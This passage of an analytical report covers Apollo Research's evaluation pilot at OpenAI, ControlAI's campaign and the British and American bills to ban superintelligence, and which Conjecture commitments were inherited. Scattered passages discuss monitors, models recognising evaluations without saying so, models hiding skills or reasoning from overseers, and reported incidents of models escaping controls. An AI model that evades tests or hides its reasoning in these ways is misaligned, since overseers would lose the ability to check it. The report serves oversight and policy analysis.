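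The table combines terms from Apollo's and OpenAI's statements, as reported by UA.News, Infobae and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz on thezvi.

| | What Apollo may do | What OpenAI controls |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Test selected public and unreleased models, and query versions from partway through training | Which models, periods and claims Apollo may examine |
| Records | Read relevant code, training data, scores, available chains of thought and behaviour flagged by monitors | It may withhold material for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, but not because it is unfavourable |
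| Staff | Talk to authorised employees and suggest whom to include | It chooses the employees and handles follow-up questions about confidential matters |
| Reports | Publish its own conclusions and explain how any redactions affect them | It may ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo also may not publish anything it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week. Apollo could report this if it found the gap in the logs, but if the logs were outside the agreed scope, it would have to ask OpenAI for confirmation. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could disclose OpenAI's refusal and explain how it limited Apollo's conclusions, but could not disclose what the engineer had said.

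Apollo called this freedom to explain its own limits "meta-transparency" and treated it as an essential condition. On paper, this improves on some earlier arrangements. In June, METR (2026) prefaced its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text. METR needed this approval even though it is a non-profit, free from commercial pressure. Under Apollo's terms, readers will still have to trust conclusions whose evidence they may not be able to see.

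Payment is a lesser concern. Infobae reports that Apollo and Goodfire are paid for their work at OpenAI, whereas METR and Transluce take no fee, though they may accept credits for computing or for using OpenAI's models. Auditors are commonly paid for assessments, and this is not the outside business that the evaluators' open letter objected to. But the fee gives Apollo another reason to want the pilot to lead to a longer contract.

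OpenAI did offer one check on its managers. The Safety and Security Committee, which oversees these matters for the board of the OpenAI Foundation, will see the full reports, unlike the public, and may speak to the evaluators directly. The committee has authority over the company, but it is part of OpenAI, and the public will not automatically learn how it responds to a bad result.

### Altman's pledge and the critics

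On 12 September Dario Amodei had called for embedded evaluators, and Anthropic had committed to having them. Altman promised that OpenAI would match that commitment. Anthropic said its evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's and be free to watch training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and uses its models.

Mowshowitz welcomed the pilot and the choice of assessors, but thought it clearly fell short of Altman's promise. He pointed out that the assignments were short, that assessors would have no access to the company's Slack messages, and that OpenAI limited whom they could talk to. He also noticed that OpenAI's announcement cited the White House accord but left out Altman's stronger promise, and he took this as a sign that the company was retreating from that promise.

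Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired made the same complaint. They had been closely involved in METR's work on the Hugging Face attack, and thought the terms would make it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wanted. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled seeing outside assessors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access during his last week at the company. He asked colleagues why anyone was negotiating when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. He appears to be the same Balesni who helped start Apollo and led its 2024 paper on safety cases.

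Balesni was describing negotiations he had seen, and the published terms match his account, though people whom a company has just dismissed may well judge it harshly. OpenAI reportedly fired the three for sharing information improperly during an outside safety collaboration. Mowshowitz argued that, justified or not, the dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking frankly to assessors. The rule on conversations would be of little use if employees were afraid to talk.

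OpenAI said that its procedures had to balance deep access against security and confidentiality, and that this was only a first phase. The concern is legitimate, since six outsiders with free access to unreleased models and training methods would be valuable targets for spies. But it is a better reason for secure computers and strict rules on what leaves the building than for letting OpenAI choose which employees may talk. Apollo had asked for more access, equivalent to an employee's and including documents that a developer might prefer to hide. In September, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions.

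In the pilot, Apollo can still do much of the work of checking whether training rewarded subversion without access to Slack, if it gets the relevant tasks, scores and intermediate models. The restrictions are a bigger obstacle to studying how people at OpenAI respond to warnings. Mowshowitz noted that none of the four assessments covers the company's compliance with its own safety practices. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents, citing Hugging Face as its example, but OpenAI agreed instead to an assessment of misbehaviour in one large training run. If Hawley's account of the weeks before the attack is correct, the pilot doesn't cover the failure that contributed most to it.

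Apollo gave no starting date. Even if its team began on the day of the announcement, the four months would run until mid-March 2027.

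## ControlAI's campaign to ban superintelligence, 2025 and 2026

ControlAI wanted laws that no AI company could opt out of, whereas Apollo can work inside OpenAI only while OpenAI agrees to it. In 2025 and 2026 ControlAI tried to get these laws by explaining the danger of human extinction to legislators one at a time. In September 2026 legislators in Britain and the United States introduced bills to ban superintelligence. ControlAI wrote the British bill and advised on the American one. The British government declined to support the British bill and President Donald Trump opposed the aim of the American one, so neither was close to becoming law.

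### The Direct Institutional Plan

ControlAI published its method in March 2025 as the Direct Institutional Plan. Staff brief legislators individually and then ask each to support a public statement. Meanwhile, ControlAI encourages voters to write to their representatives. Once enough legislators agree, it offers them a draft law to introduce.

The plan assumes that the main obstacle is ignorance. According to *Superintelligent AI*, the front page of ControlAI's website, most lawmakers have never heard of superintelligence or its risks. A briefing can inform one legislator, but a legislator who agrees in private may keep quiet for fear of looking foolish. The public statement reduces that fear, because every signature shows other legislators that the position is respectable. In his forum comments, Miotti described this as building "common knowledge", meaning that people learn about the danger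 and also that others know about it.

Miotti expected supporters in a parliament to make it easier to get further meetings there, and supporters in one country to make it easier to start in another. ControlAI began with no supporters in Britain, but in Canada, Germany and the United States its staff could begin by saying that dozens of British lawmakers from several parties already recognised the risk. They also revise the briefing every week based on what happens in meetings.

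The briefings began in November 2024. The Guardian reported that more than 100 British parliamentarians supported the campaign by December 2025, and by June 2026 more than 30 Canadian lawmakers did too. In August 2026 ControlAI said it had briefed more than 400 lawmakers in the four countries and had the support of more than 125 in Britain. Outsiders cannot check the number of briefings, but ControlAI lists its British supporters by name, including Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI.

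If all of these roughly 155 British and Canadian supporters signed after a briefing, ControlAI won over slightly less than two in five of the lawmakers it briefed. That is a good rate for such an unfamiliar subject, though the most sympathetic lawmakers were probably also the most willing to meet. Growth in British support seems to have slowed, from about 100 new supporters in the first 13 months to about 25 in the next eight. But these figures are rounded, and ControlAI was also expanding into other countries, so the slowdown may be weak evidence about how well its method works.

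Supporting a statement also commits a legislator to very little. The two Houses of Parliament have well over 1,300 members, and fewer than one in ten had signed. Some went further. In a House of Lords debate on 8 January 2026, a peer asked the government to recognise the extinction threat, prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain and champion an international ban (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Three weeks later, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath opened a debate on an international moratorium and thanked ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In Canada, Leahy and Alfour testified for ControlAI to the House of Commons ethics committee in December 2025, Miotti testified there in March 2026, and Leahy spoke to a Senate committee in April.

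To reach voters, ControlAI briefs journalists and online creators and helps them make educational videos and articles about superintelligence. It says it has informed millions of people in this and other ways, though audience figures don't show how many changed their minds. It also says it has helped tens of thousands of people contact their representatives, and it attributes British lawmakers' support partly to the thousands of messages they received.

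ControlAI uses polls to show politicians that voters already agree with it. It has commissioned them since the Bletchley campaign, and its website links to TIME's coverage of a British poll on AI law. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, cites other polls in which four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, and 67 per cent think AI is advancing too quickly. These answers are good evidence that people want regulation, but weaker evidence that they would accept a ban backed by long prison sentences.

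The AI industry can spend far more on politics than ControlAI. Miotti noted that lobbyists in Washington received nearly $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. A political fund backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz was raising more than $125 million to oppose candidates who favoured regulation. Miotti said his estimate of ControlAI's chances already allowed for growing opposition from the companies, and that he didn't expect a larger budget for ControlAI to provoke much more.

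### Leahy's move to Washington and the end of Conjecture's original project

In 2026 Leahy moved to Washington to lead ControlAI's American work. Miotti called the move recent in a forum comment, and on 9 September Wired described Leahy as head of ControlAI's US division. Sayer Ji (2026), a newsletter writer and persistent critic of ControlAI, calls Leahy Conjecture's former chief executive. Neither Miotti nor Ji says when or why Leahy left that post.

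ControlAI's earlier arguments suggest a reason. Miotti and his co-authors conceded in the MAGIC proposal that cognitive emulation could not compete with ordinary networks. If Leahy agreed, Conjecture's main project could succeed commercially only after governments restrained its competitors, most of which are American. A campaign in Washington would then be more urgent than running a small AI company in London. This is an inference from the strategy, and Leahy may have had other reasons.

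Miotti's comments also link to a retrospective on Conjecture. People usually write one when a project is over, so Conjecture had probably stopped its original work by then, even if it still existed as a legal entity. Ji describes ControlAI as essentially Conjecture's leadership in "a new corporate wrapper". He is largely right about the people, but ControlAI's British company, registered as Secure Future Research Ltd, dates from 22 August 2023, and the two organisations operated side by side for years, so ControlAI was not a late replacement for a failing company.

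### Sobel's bill in Britain

Alex Sobel, a Labour member of parliament, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) reports that ControlAI had published the bill the day before and said it had drafted the text. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* discloses that Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, helped with the text.

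This is the bill in Miotti's post "First Bill Introduced to Ban Superintelligent AI". In a column for the radio station LBC, he called it the world's first. Sobel made a narrower claim, telling the Commons that it was the first such bill in any G7 parliament, according to Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*.

ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence by the harm a system could do. It covers any AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can overpower or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The bill that Sobel introduced has an almost identical definition, as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

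Nobody can safely build such a system to find out whether it meets the definition, so the draft also regulates three kinds of precursor:

- **Resources:** the Home Secretary must list computing power and may add others. Large suppliers would have to record who uses it, and any supplier would have to report suspected offences.
- **Skills:** breaking into computers, manipulating people into doing harm, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. The draft counts a skill only if the AI can use it without meaningful human direction.
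- **Accelerants:** goals that would make superintelligence much easier to build. The draft names only one, AI that carries out AI research with substantial autonomy.

The draft makes it a crime to develop superintelligence deliberately or recklessly, or to help others do so. This is much broader than it first appears, because helping includes work designed to improve one of the listed skills significantly. For example, a security firm might train an AI agent to break into its clients' systems and report the weaknesses. If the agent could also break in without permission and without human direction, the firm might have committed an offence by improving it. Good intentions are not a defence, and the draft makes no exception for security work. The maximum penalty for helping is life imprisonment, the same as for building superintelligence itself.

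For recklessness, the draft presumes a substantial risk if a company's work has significantly improved a listed skill. Prosecutors would still have to show that the company ignored the risk or went ahead when a reasonable developer would not have. Breaking official rules on precautions such as filtering dangerous material out of training data would usually be enough to prove this. Following a voluntary industry code would not be a defence to a charge of deliberate development, so a company could not rely on its responsible scaling policy against that charge.

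Autonomous AI research would carry the same penalties. The draft would still let researchers use AI if a person approves the aims and methods before each important stage. Companies that deliberately broke the ban would face fines of up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and courts would order the model and its copies destroyed.

The draft's inspectors would have powers that Apollo lacks at OpenAI. They could enter a company's premises, demand access to any AI system and test it without the company watching. They could also forbid the company from keeping a record of the test, which would make it harder to train later models to pass. The Home Secretary could order a company to stop a dangerous activity for up to six months, even if it had broken no law, and could renew the order after explaining why to Parliament.

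The draft does not limit training by computing power, dropping the fixed cap of 10²⁴ operations in ControlAI's 2023 plan. Better algorithms would make a fixed cap obsolete, but without one, companies would have to wait for detailed regulations to know how the law applied to them. The clause meant to punish companies that break the rules on precautions mistakenly refers to a subsection about the government's reviews of those rules, instead of the one that creates the offence.

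The British government had already decided not to support the bill when Sobel stood up. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that the government was exploring narrower measures against national security risks. On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to change his mind. They also wanted him to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a treaty, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The government repeated that the bill was not the right approach.

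This letter had far fewer signatures than the campaign statement, but it is a stronger sign of commitment because it asked for support for a particular law. Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading, its first full debate, for 13 November. Private members' bills without government support rarely get enough time to pass, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* predicted that this one would go little further.

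### The Sanders–Casar bill in the United States

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who usually votes with the Democrats, and Greg Casar, a Democrat in the House of Representatives, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. Sanders introduced the Senate bill on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House bill the next day. Miotti's post "The First American Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI Is Here" is presumably about this legislation. Sanders announced his bill before Sobel's, but Sobel was the first to introduce his.

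The sponsors changed their published definition in those three weeks. Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Many people would call such a system AGI, and some would say it already existed. The press release of 23 September, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, instead described AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains". Both versions also covered AI capable of disempowering humanity.

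The bill would also ban systems that show warning signs such as evading shutdown, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, improving themselves or helping to design weapons of mass destruction. Nobody could own or fund such a system, according to HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*.

The pause would have the largest immediate effect. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House bill's pause generally applies to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, the same threshold as in the EU AI Act. Companies could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems, or release new ones, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and safety rules in place. Since even GPT-4 probably exceeded this threshold, the pause would stop nearly all work on leading models.

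The table sets the American bill beside ControlAI's draft of the British one.

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of superintelligence | AI that can overpower or get around the state's security forces or government, and so seriously damage national security | AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains, or can destroy or disempower humanity |
| Pause on other advanced AI | None in general, though officials could suspend particular activities | Covers systems above 10²⁵ operations until the new department is ready |
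| Penalties for individuals | Up to life in prison | Up to 20 years in prison for some violations, or a 10-year ban from the industry for others |
| Penalties for companies | Up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater | Dissolution and confiscation of assets |
| International action | A duty to seek a treaty and hold ministerial meetings twice a year | A policy of seeking agreements, supported by export controls |

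Sanders and Casar compared the 20-year maximum to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Ji points out that American law punishes that crime with at least 25 years in prison. The British draft, which allows a life sentence, is closer to that penalty.

Some employees of AI companies endorsed the American bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thought the most likely outcome of the current path was an existential catastrophe.

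### The American bill after the November elections

On 3 November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. On 4 November Yassamin Ansari, an original sponsor of the House bill, said that the pause and the ban should be at the top of the party's agenda "on day 1".

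The victory did not immediately change the bill's position. Both versions were still in committee. Bills that Congress has not passed lapse when its term ends in early January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs. The bill's supporters would then need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority block a vote. Even if every Democrat agreed, they would need four Republican votes.

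Trump could still veto the bill. He told the United Nations in September that his government would "only encourage superintelligence", Common Dreams reported. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so supporters would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives if every Democrat voted in favour. Wiblin thought it would be very hard to get that many votes for any strong AI law at the current level of public concern. He saw better prospects for narrower measures, such as protecting models from theft and requiring companies to report incidents.

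### The dispute over definitions and enforcement

*Superintelligence ban*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, summarises critics' arguments that no precise line separates very advanced AI from superintelligence, that a ban would be hard to enforce, and that it could push research underground. The two bills illustrate the first problem. A system that greatly outperformed people at science, law and engineering but could not threaten the state would meet the American definition of superintelligence but not the British one. A system that could only hack, but well enough to disable the police and the armed forces, might meet the British definition and fail the first American test.

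ControlAI's own definition of superintelligence also varies. Its website describes it as AI more powerful than any person, company or nation. Before the bill, ControlAI had worked with Sobel on an amendment to let ministers shut down data centres in an emergency. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* defined superintelligence as AI that can compromise national security by itself, escape human oversight and upset international stability.

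The rules on precursors are ControlAI's best answer, because officials can test whether a model is getting better at hacking long before it can defeat an army. These rules make the ban more practical, but they also widen it to cover skills that today's models already have to some degree. The ban also relies on inspectors' tests, and a model might still recognise these and hide its skills even if they were kept secret from the company.

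### Development abroad and the case for slowing down

ControlAI's draft of a British ban exempts activities wholly outside the United Kingdom, so it would not stop developers working only in California or Beijing. It would apply if a substantial part of the work took place in the UK. Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, could therefore fall under the law even if it trained its models abroad.

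Miotti accepts that national laws are not enough and presents them as a first step to a treaty. In his LBC column, *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, he proposed that countries start with bilateral agreements and enforce them through deterrence and Western control of advanced chips. He wrote that this "does not mean a global regulator". He had therefore given up MAGIC, the part of his 2023 plan that governments were least likely to accept.

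The new version requires less institution-building but depends more on pressure from powerful states. Chip controls would be less effective against China, which can make some of its own chips, and a threat against another nuclear power might fail or start a conflict. RedState's *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026) asked who would enforce a worldwide ban, since the Senate has no authority abroad. Both bills call for negotiating with other countries, not legislating for them, but neither explains how to persuade a country that refuses.

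In September, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI supported slowing or "pacing" AI development. Miotti answered that slowing the path to superintelligence "would do nothing" about the extinction threat. This overstates the case, because extra time could help researchers find ways to control powerful AI, or help governments agree on a treaty. Miotti himself had proposed a 20-year ban in *A Narrow Path* partly to make time for such work. His argument is sounder as a warning that delay helps only if people use it to solve the problem, and that voluntary pacing lets the most reckless company set the speed.

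### Drafting and funding

Ji's main complaint is that neither sponsor told the public in their press materials that ControlAI had worked on the text. He originally claimed that ControlAI had drafted both bills, and RedState repeated the claim. He corrected it on 9 November because his own sources had reported that ControlAI wrote the British bill and only consulted on the American one. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026), published in TIME, was one of those sources. Ji also acknowledged that Sobel had thanked ControlAI in the House of Commons.

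The complaint about Britain is weak, because ControlAI had announced that it was drafting a bill and published the text before Sobel introduced it. Campaign groups have often helped backbenchers to write bills, although Wired called ControlAI's role unprecedented. The complaint about America is stronger, because Sanders's announcement did not mention ControlAI's involvement. But shortly afterwards Miotti said publicly that ControlAI had shared a draft bill with congressional offices of both parties over the preceding months. ControlAI also claims on its website to have written draft bills for both countries.

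ControlAI has been less open about money. The Guardian and Wired both named Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, as a supporter, but neither gave an amount. He is the only donor Ji could identify. ControlAI's British company doesn't have to disclose its income or donors in the accounts it files, and its American organisation doesn't have to publish donors' names. Because ControlAI asks legislators to put its text into criminal law, it should expect people to ask who funds it, and meeting the legal disclosure requirements doesn't answer that question.

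Ji suspects a commercial motive because Tallinn led an early investment round in Anthropic and is an observer on its board. Ji argues that the American bill would favour companies that keep their models' weights private, as Anthropic does, over developers who publish them, because anyone can modify a published model. His argument best fits the definition of 3 September, which covered AI that someone could "easily" modify into superintelligence. But the pause would also stop Anthropic from training or fine-tuning its most advanced models, and the ban would prevent it from building superintelligence. An investor trying to protect Anthropic's profits would be unlikely to choose this policy. Tallinn had also signed a public call for a ban in October 2025, so he may have been funding a policy he believed in.

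### What ControlAI contributed

The summer's incidents gave legislators a reason to act that was independent of the campaign. Sanders's office cited models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that had escaped controls or entered other organisations' systems to justify the bill, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Sobel also used the July attack on Hugging Face as evidence in an article for PoliticsHome. Jacob Coxon then resigned from Anthropic, warning that superintelligence could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Miotti noted that the letter to Burnham followed three days later.

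But the incidents don't explain the form of the British proposal. ControlAI had a draft of the bill by May, two months before the Hugging Face attack, and peers had been asking for similar measures in January. In June ControlAI's adviser Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, proposed that Britain ban superintelligence at home and then build a coalition for a global ban. Because of its Direct Institutional Plan, ControlAI already had a bill, a sponsor and more than 100 supporters when the news made the subject urgent.

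ControlAI's influence on the American bill is harder to see. Both bills target AI that could disempower people, treat self-improving AI as a warning sign and call for international agreements, but other campaigners had already made these arguments. The Future of Life Institute had organised the October 2025 call for a ban, whose signatories ranged from the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Sanders had already proposed halting the construction of AI data centres. The pause was probably Sanders's idea and not ControlAI's, since Miotti described his own American draft as a ban on superintelligence that would let other AI development continue.

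Along with at least three other groups, ControlAI also supported a narrower measure, the AI Kill Switch Act, an American bill to let the government intervene when AI systems go rogue, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu. The British government rejected a kill switch while considering other targeted measures. In October, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that ministers were still struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

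## Which EleutherAI and Conjecture commitments each organisation kept

Apollo Research and ControlAI agree with EleutherAI and Conjecture on many points, but so do people in AI safety who never worked at either. Agreement alone is therefore poor evidence that a commitment was inherited. The case is much better if the commitment meets three conditions:

- EleutherAI or Conjecture held it, as a published text or a documented act shows.
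- A named person who had worked there carried it to the new organisation.
- It was not already common across AI safety.

The last condition will exclude some real cases of influence, since people can pick up a common belief from a particular employer, but outsiders can't tell when this has happened. METR and PauseAI are useful comparisons because neither grew out of Conjecture. METR tests advanced models for dangerous behaviour, as Apollo does. PauseAI, a protest movement that the Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma started in spring 2023, wants a worldwide halt to training more powerful AI, a goal close to ControlAI's.

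Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) asked staff to practise "meta-honesty", which meant admitting, if asked directly, that the company kept secrets and explaining why. In 2026 Apollo used the word "meta-transparency" for its freedom to explain what it could not report about OpenAI. The ideas are close, but there is no evidence that any of the researchers who came to Apollo from Conjecture passed the idea on. They had all left Apollo by 2026, and people on LessWrong had been discussing meta-honesty for years.

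In the table, a commitment is "kept" if it meets all three conditions with its content intact, and "changed" if it meets them with its content altered. "Dropped" means the organisation acts against the commitment or does without it. "Not distinctive" means the organisation holds the view, but either nobody can be shown to have carried it over or it was already common.

| Commitment | EleutherAI or Conjecture | Apollo | ControlAI |
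|---|---|---|---|
| Open release of models and code | EleutherAI published GPT-NeoX-20B with snapshots of its training (2022) | Dropped: new projects are secret by default (2023) | Dropped: MAGIC would have kept advanced models to itself (2023) |
| Outsiders' ability to inspect AI systems | EleutherAI wanted researchers with few resources to have the weights (2021) | Not distinctive: it asks for private access for evaluators (2026) | Not distinctive: its draft bill gives access to state inspectors (2026) |
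| Expectation of dangerous AI soon | Conjecture thought AGI was a few years away (2022) | Not distinctive: it expects rapid progress (2026) | Not distinctive: Miotti put dangerous systems two to five years away (2023) |
| Interpretability as a foundation for safety | Conjecture built its first research plan on it (2022) | Kept until 2025, then changed: it asks for access to models' internals but has no interpretability team | Changed: developers would have to establish a system's limits in advance (2024) |
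| Secrecy about hazardous findings | Conjecture sorted projects into three tiers (2022) | Kept: it uses the same three tiers (2023) | Changed, then dropped: MAGIC's scientists would have had a legal duty of secrecy (2023) |
| Commercial funding | Conjecture raised about $10 million from investors (2022) | Not distinctive: it took investment after its Conjecture researchers had left (2026) | Dropped: it is a non-profit |
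| Distrust of companies' self-regulation | EleutherAI compared restricted access to security theatre (2021) | Not distinctive: it doubts developers' own safety claims (2026) | Kept: it campaigned against responsible scaling policies (2023) |

### Secrecy

Apollo's rules on secrecy are the commitment most clearly carried over from Conjecture. In November 2022, Conjecture complained that no other organisation had publicly committed to a policy like its own. Eight months later, Apollo Research published one. Braun, who had come from Conjecture, drafted it with Hobbhahn, and Sharkey gave feedback. They credited an existing scheme, almost certainly Conjecture's, for their tiers and said they also drew on "our own experiences with infohazard policies".

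| | Conjecture, July 2022 | Apollo, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Named individuals | Selected individuals |
| Private | Stated groups, such as the company or part of the alignment community | All employees and sometimes chosen outsiders |
| Public | Anyone | Anyone |
| Default for a new project | Secret if it could conceivably advance AI capabilities | Secret |
| Who can make a private project public | Every member of the project, with a strong majority of trusted outsiders | The director, after consulting whoever proposed the project |
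| Main worry | Ideas that bring AGI closer | The same, plus findings that criminals or others could misuse |

Apollo's default on publication was stricter than Conjecture's, but its policy made it easier to publish later. At Conjecture, one reluctant colleague could stop a private project from being made public. Apollo promised to actively try to publish everything it considered safe, because publication speeds up research, lets AI companies use the results and lets academics criticise them. EleutherAI had given similar reasons for releasing models.

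Apollo's policy passes the test because it uses Conjecture's three tiers of secrecy and makes information secret by default, and because two people who had worked at Conjecture helped to write it. Tiers alone would not be enough. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six, and critics had compared Conjecture's policy to ordinary practice at hedge funds and in classified research.

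Apollo's reasons for secrecy have since broadened. Conjecture was trying to stop ideas from spreading, but Apollo, as an auditor, also has clients to protect. The 2023 policy already suggested hiding from Apollo's own engineers which company had made the model they were testing. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) kept the strictest level as the default and reported progress towards industry-standard information security certificates. In this respect Apollo has become more like METR, whose levels cover access to unreleased models and relations with AI companies.

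ControlAI handled Conjecture's concern differently. Under the MAGIC proposal, which Miotti helped write while he still had ties to Conjecture, scientists could have gone to prison for revealing secrets. He has since abandoned MAGIC, and ControlAI's later proposals contain no comparable rules for research findings.

### Interpretability at Apollo

Apollo's commitment to interpretability also came from Conjecture, through Sharkey, Braun and Millidge. Conjecture was abandoning that commitment, and many of its interpretability researchers left after it turned to cognitive emulation. Although the general belief that safety depends on interpretability would fail the test, because researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere shared it, the particular research programme passes. Sharkey and Braun worked on sparse autoencoders at Conjecture and went on to decompose a network's weights at Apollo.

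In April 2024, Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* still described interpretability-based evaluation as "a core part of Apollo's vision". Apollo's *Our current policy positions* lists the importance of such evaluation among the points Apollo makes to policymakers. But the last paper Apollo labels as interpretability on its website is the one on parameter decomposition from January 2025. Everything it has listed since concerns evaluations or scheming.

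Apollo still needs the kind of tool that this research was meant to produce. Its paper *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), written with the AI auditing group AVERI, argues that evaluators need access to a model's activations because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has done so. The paper's best evidence comes from Anthropic's study of its own model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic found written signs of evaluation awareness at a rate of 0.8 per cent and unwritten signs, detected in the activations, at 6.5 per cent. An evaluator who read only the model's reasoning would have missed most cases.

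Apollo therefore kept its reason for wanting interpretability but now relies on others to develop it. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Goodfire, where Apollo's former colleagues now work, is also sending researchers to OpenAI to analyse the internals of models, mainly for OpenAI's own staff. Both parts of Apollo's 2023 plan, evaluations and interpretability, have reached OpenAI, but under separate contracts.

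### Short timelines, investors and distrust of companies

Conjecture wrote in its secrecy policy that "we are not many years off from AGI". Miotti made a similar forecast in 2023, and ControlAI writes that people can already create AI to rival humanity. Leahy and Alfour could have brought this expectation from Conjecture to ControlAI. But Bengio and the heads of the leading AI companies were giving similar warnings by then, and PauseAI's campaign is based on the same expectation. Apollo's most prominent believer in rapid progress, its mission director Kokotajlo, came from OpenAI.

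Apollo took commercial funding, as Conjecture had, but the timing suggests that it was not returning to Conjecture's model. Apollo had three people from Conjecture when it chose to rely on donations. It took venture capital in 2026, after Sharkey and Braun had left, under a chief executive who had never worked at Conjecture. Apollo wanted to meet growing demand for its work, whereas Leahy had chosen commercial funding because he found charitable funders too restrictive and too cautious.

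Apollo published rules on conflicts of interest two months before it became a company. It refuses fees that depend on the outcome of an evaluation, and it accepts contract payments but no grants or investments from the organisations it evaluates. Staff may not work on the evaluation of an organisation in which they have a financial interest. Conjecture had no known equivalent, although it wasn't an auditor and had less need of one. Apollo's published rules stop an AI company from buying a stake in it but don't mention sales of monitoring software, which are now the more likely source of conflicts.

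The two organisations differ in how much they distrust self-regulation. In 2021 EleutherAI wrote that a large company can easily put a model behind a paid interface and then claim to have contributed to safety. EleutherAI thought this had many features of security theatre, meaning precautions that look reassuring but protect nobody. ControlAI made much the same criticism of responsible scaling policies in 2023. EleutherAI and ControlAI both objected that a company can get credit for safety, and face less pressure to do more, by adopting an easy measure that it controls.

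Leahy links the two, since he was defending EleutherAI's position in 2021 and was one of the people behind ControlAI's Bletchley campaign. PauseAI was equally suspicious of the companies, which weakens the case, but in 2023 this was not yet the usual view among established AI safety groups. METR had helped to develop responsible scaling policies, and several well-known researchers defended them. ControlAI's distrust of the companies therefore counts, though narrowly, as a commitment kept from EleutherAI. ControlAI did not keep EleutherAI's proposed remedy, which was to release models.

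Apollo's distrust of developers is milder. Its paper *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that a developer has little commercial reason to look for scheming that users can't see, and that even if it looks carefully, outsiders have no reason to believe a reassuring answer based on secret evidence. Apollo thinks regulation could make outside assessments compulsory but doesn't expect this to happen in time, so it mostly plans for voluntary ones. METR works on similar terms. The paper's argument doesn't depend on experience at EleutherAI or Conjecture.

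### Apollo's access and EleutherAI's openness

EleutherAI and Apollo both hold that outsiders cannot learn enough about a model from its answers alone, and they want access to much of the same material. EleutherAI released the training data, finished weights and snapshots from throughout the training of GPT-NeoX-20B to the public. In its article on training-run assessments, Apollo asks for intermediate versions of a model and for training data, tasks and scores, as in its OpenAI pilot. It also asks for a record of the developer's decisions, because a developer that sees alarming reasoning may add training examples with nicer reasoning, and doing this often enough may teach the model to hide what it is thinking.

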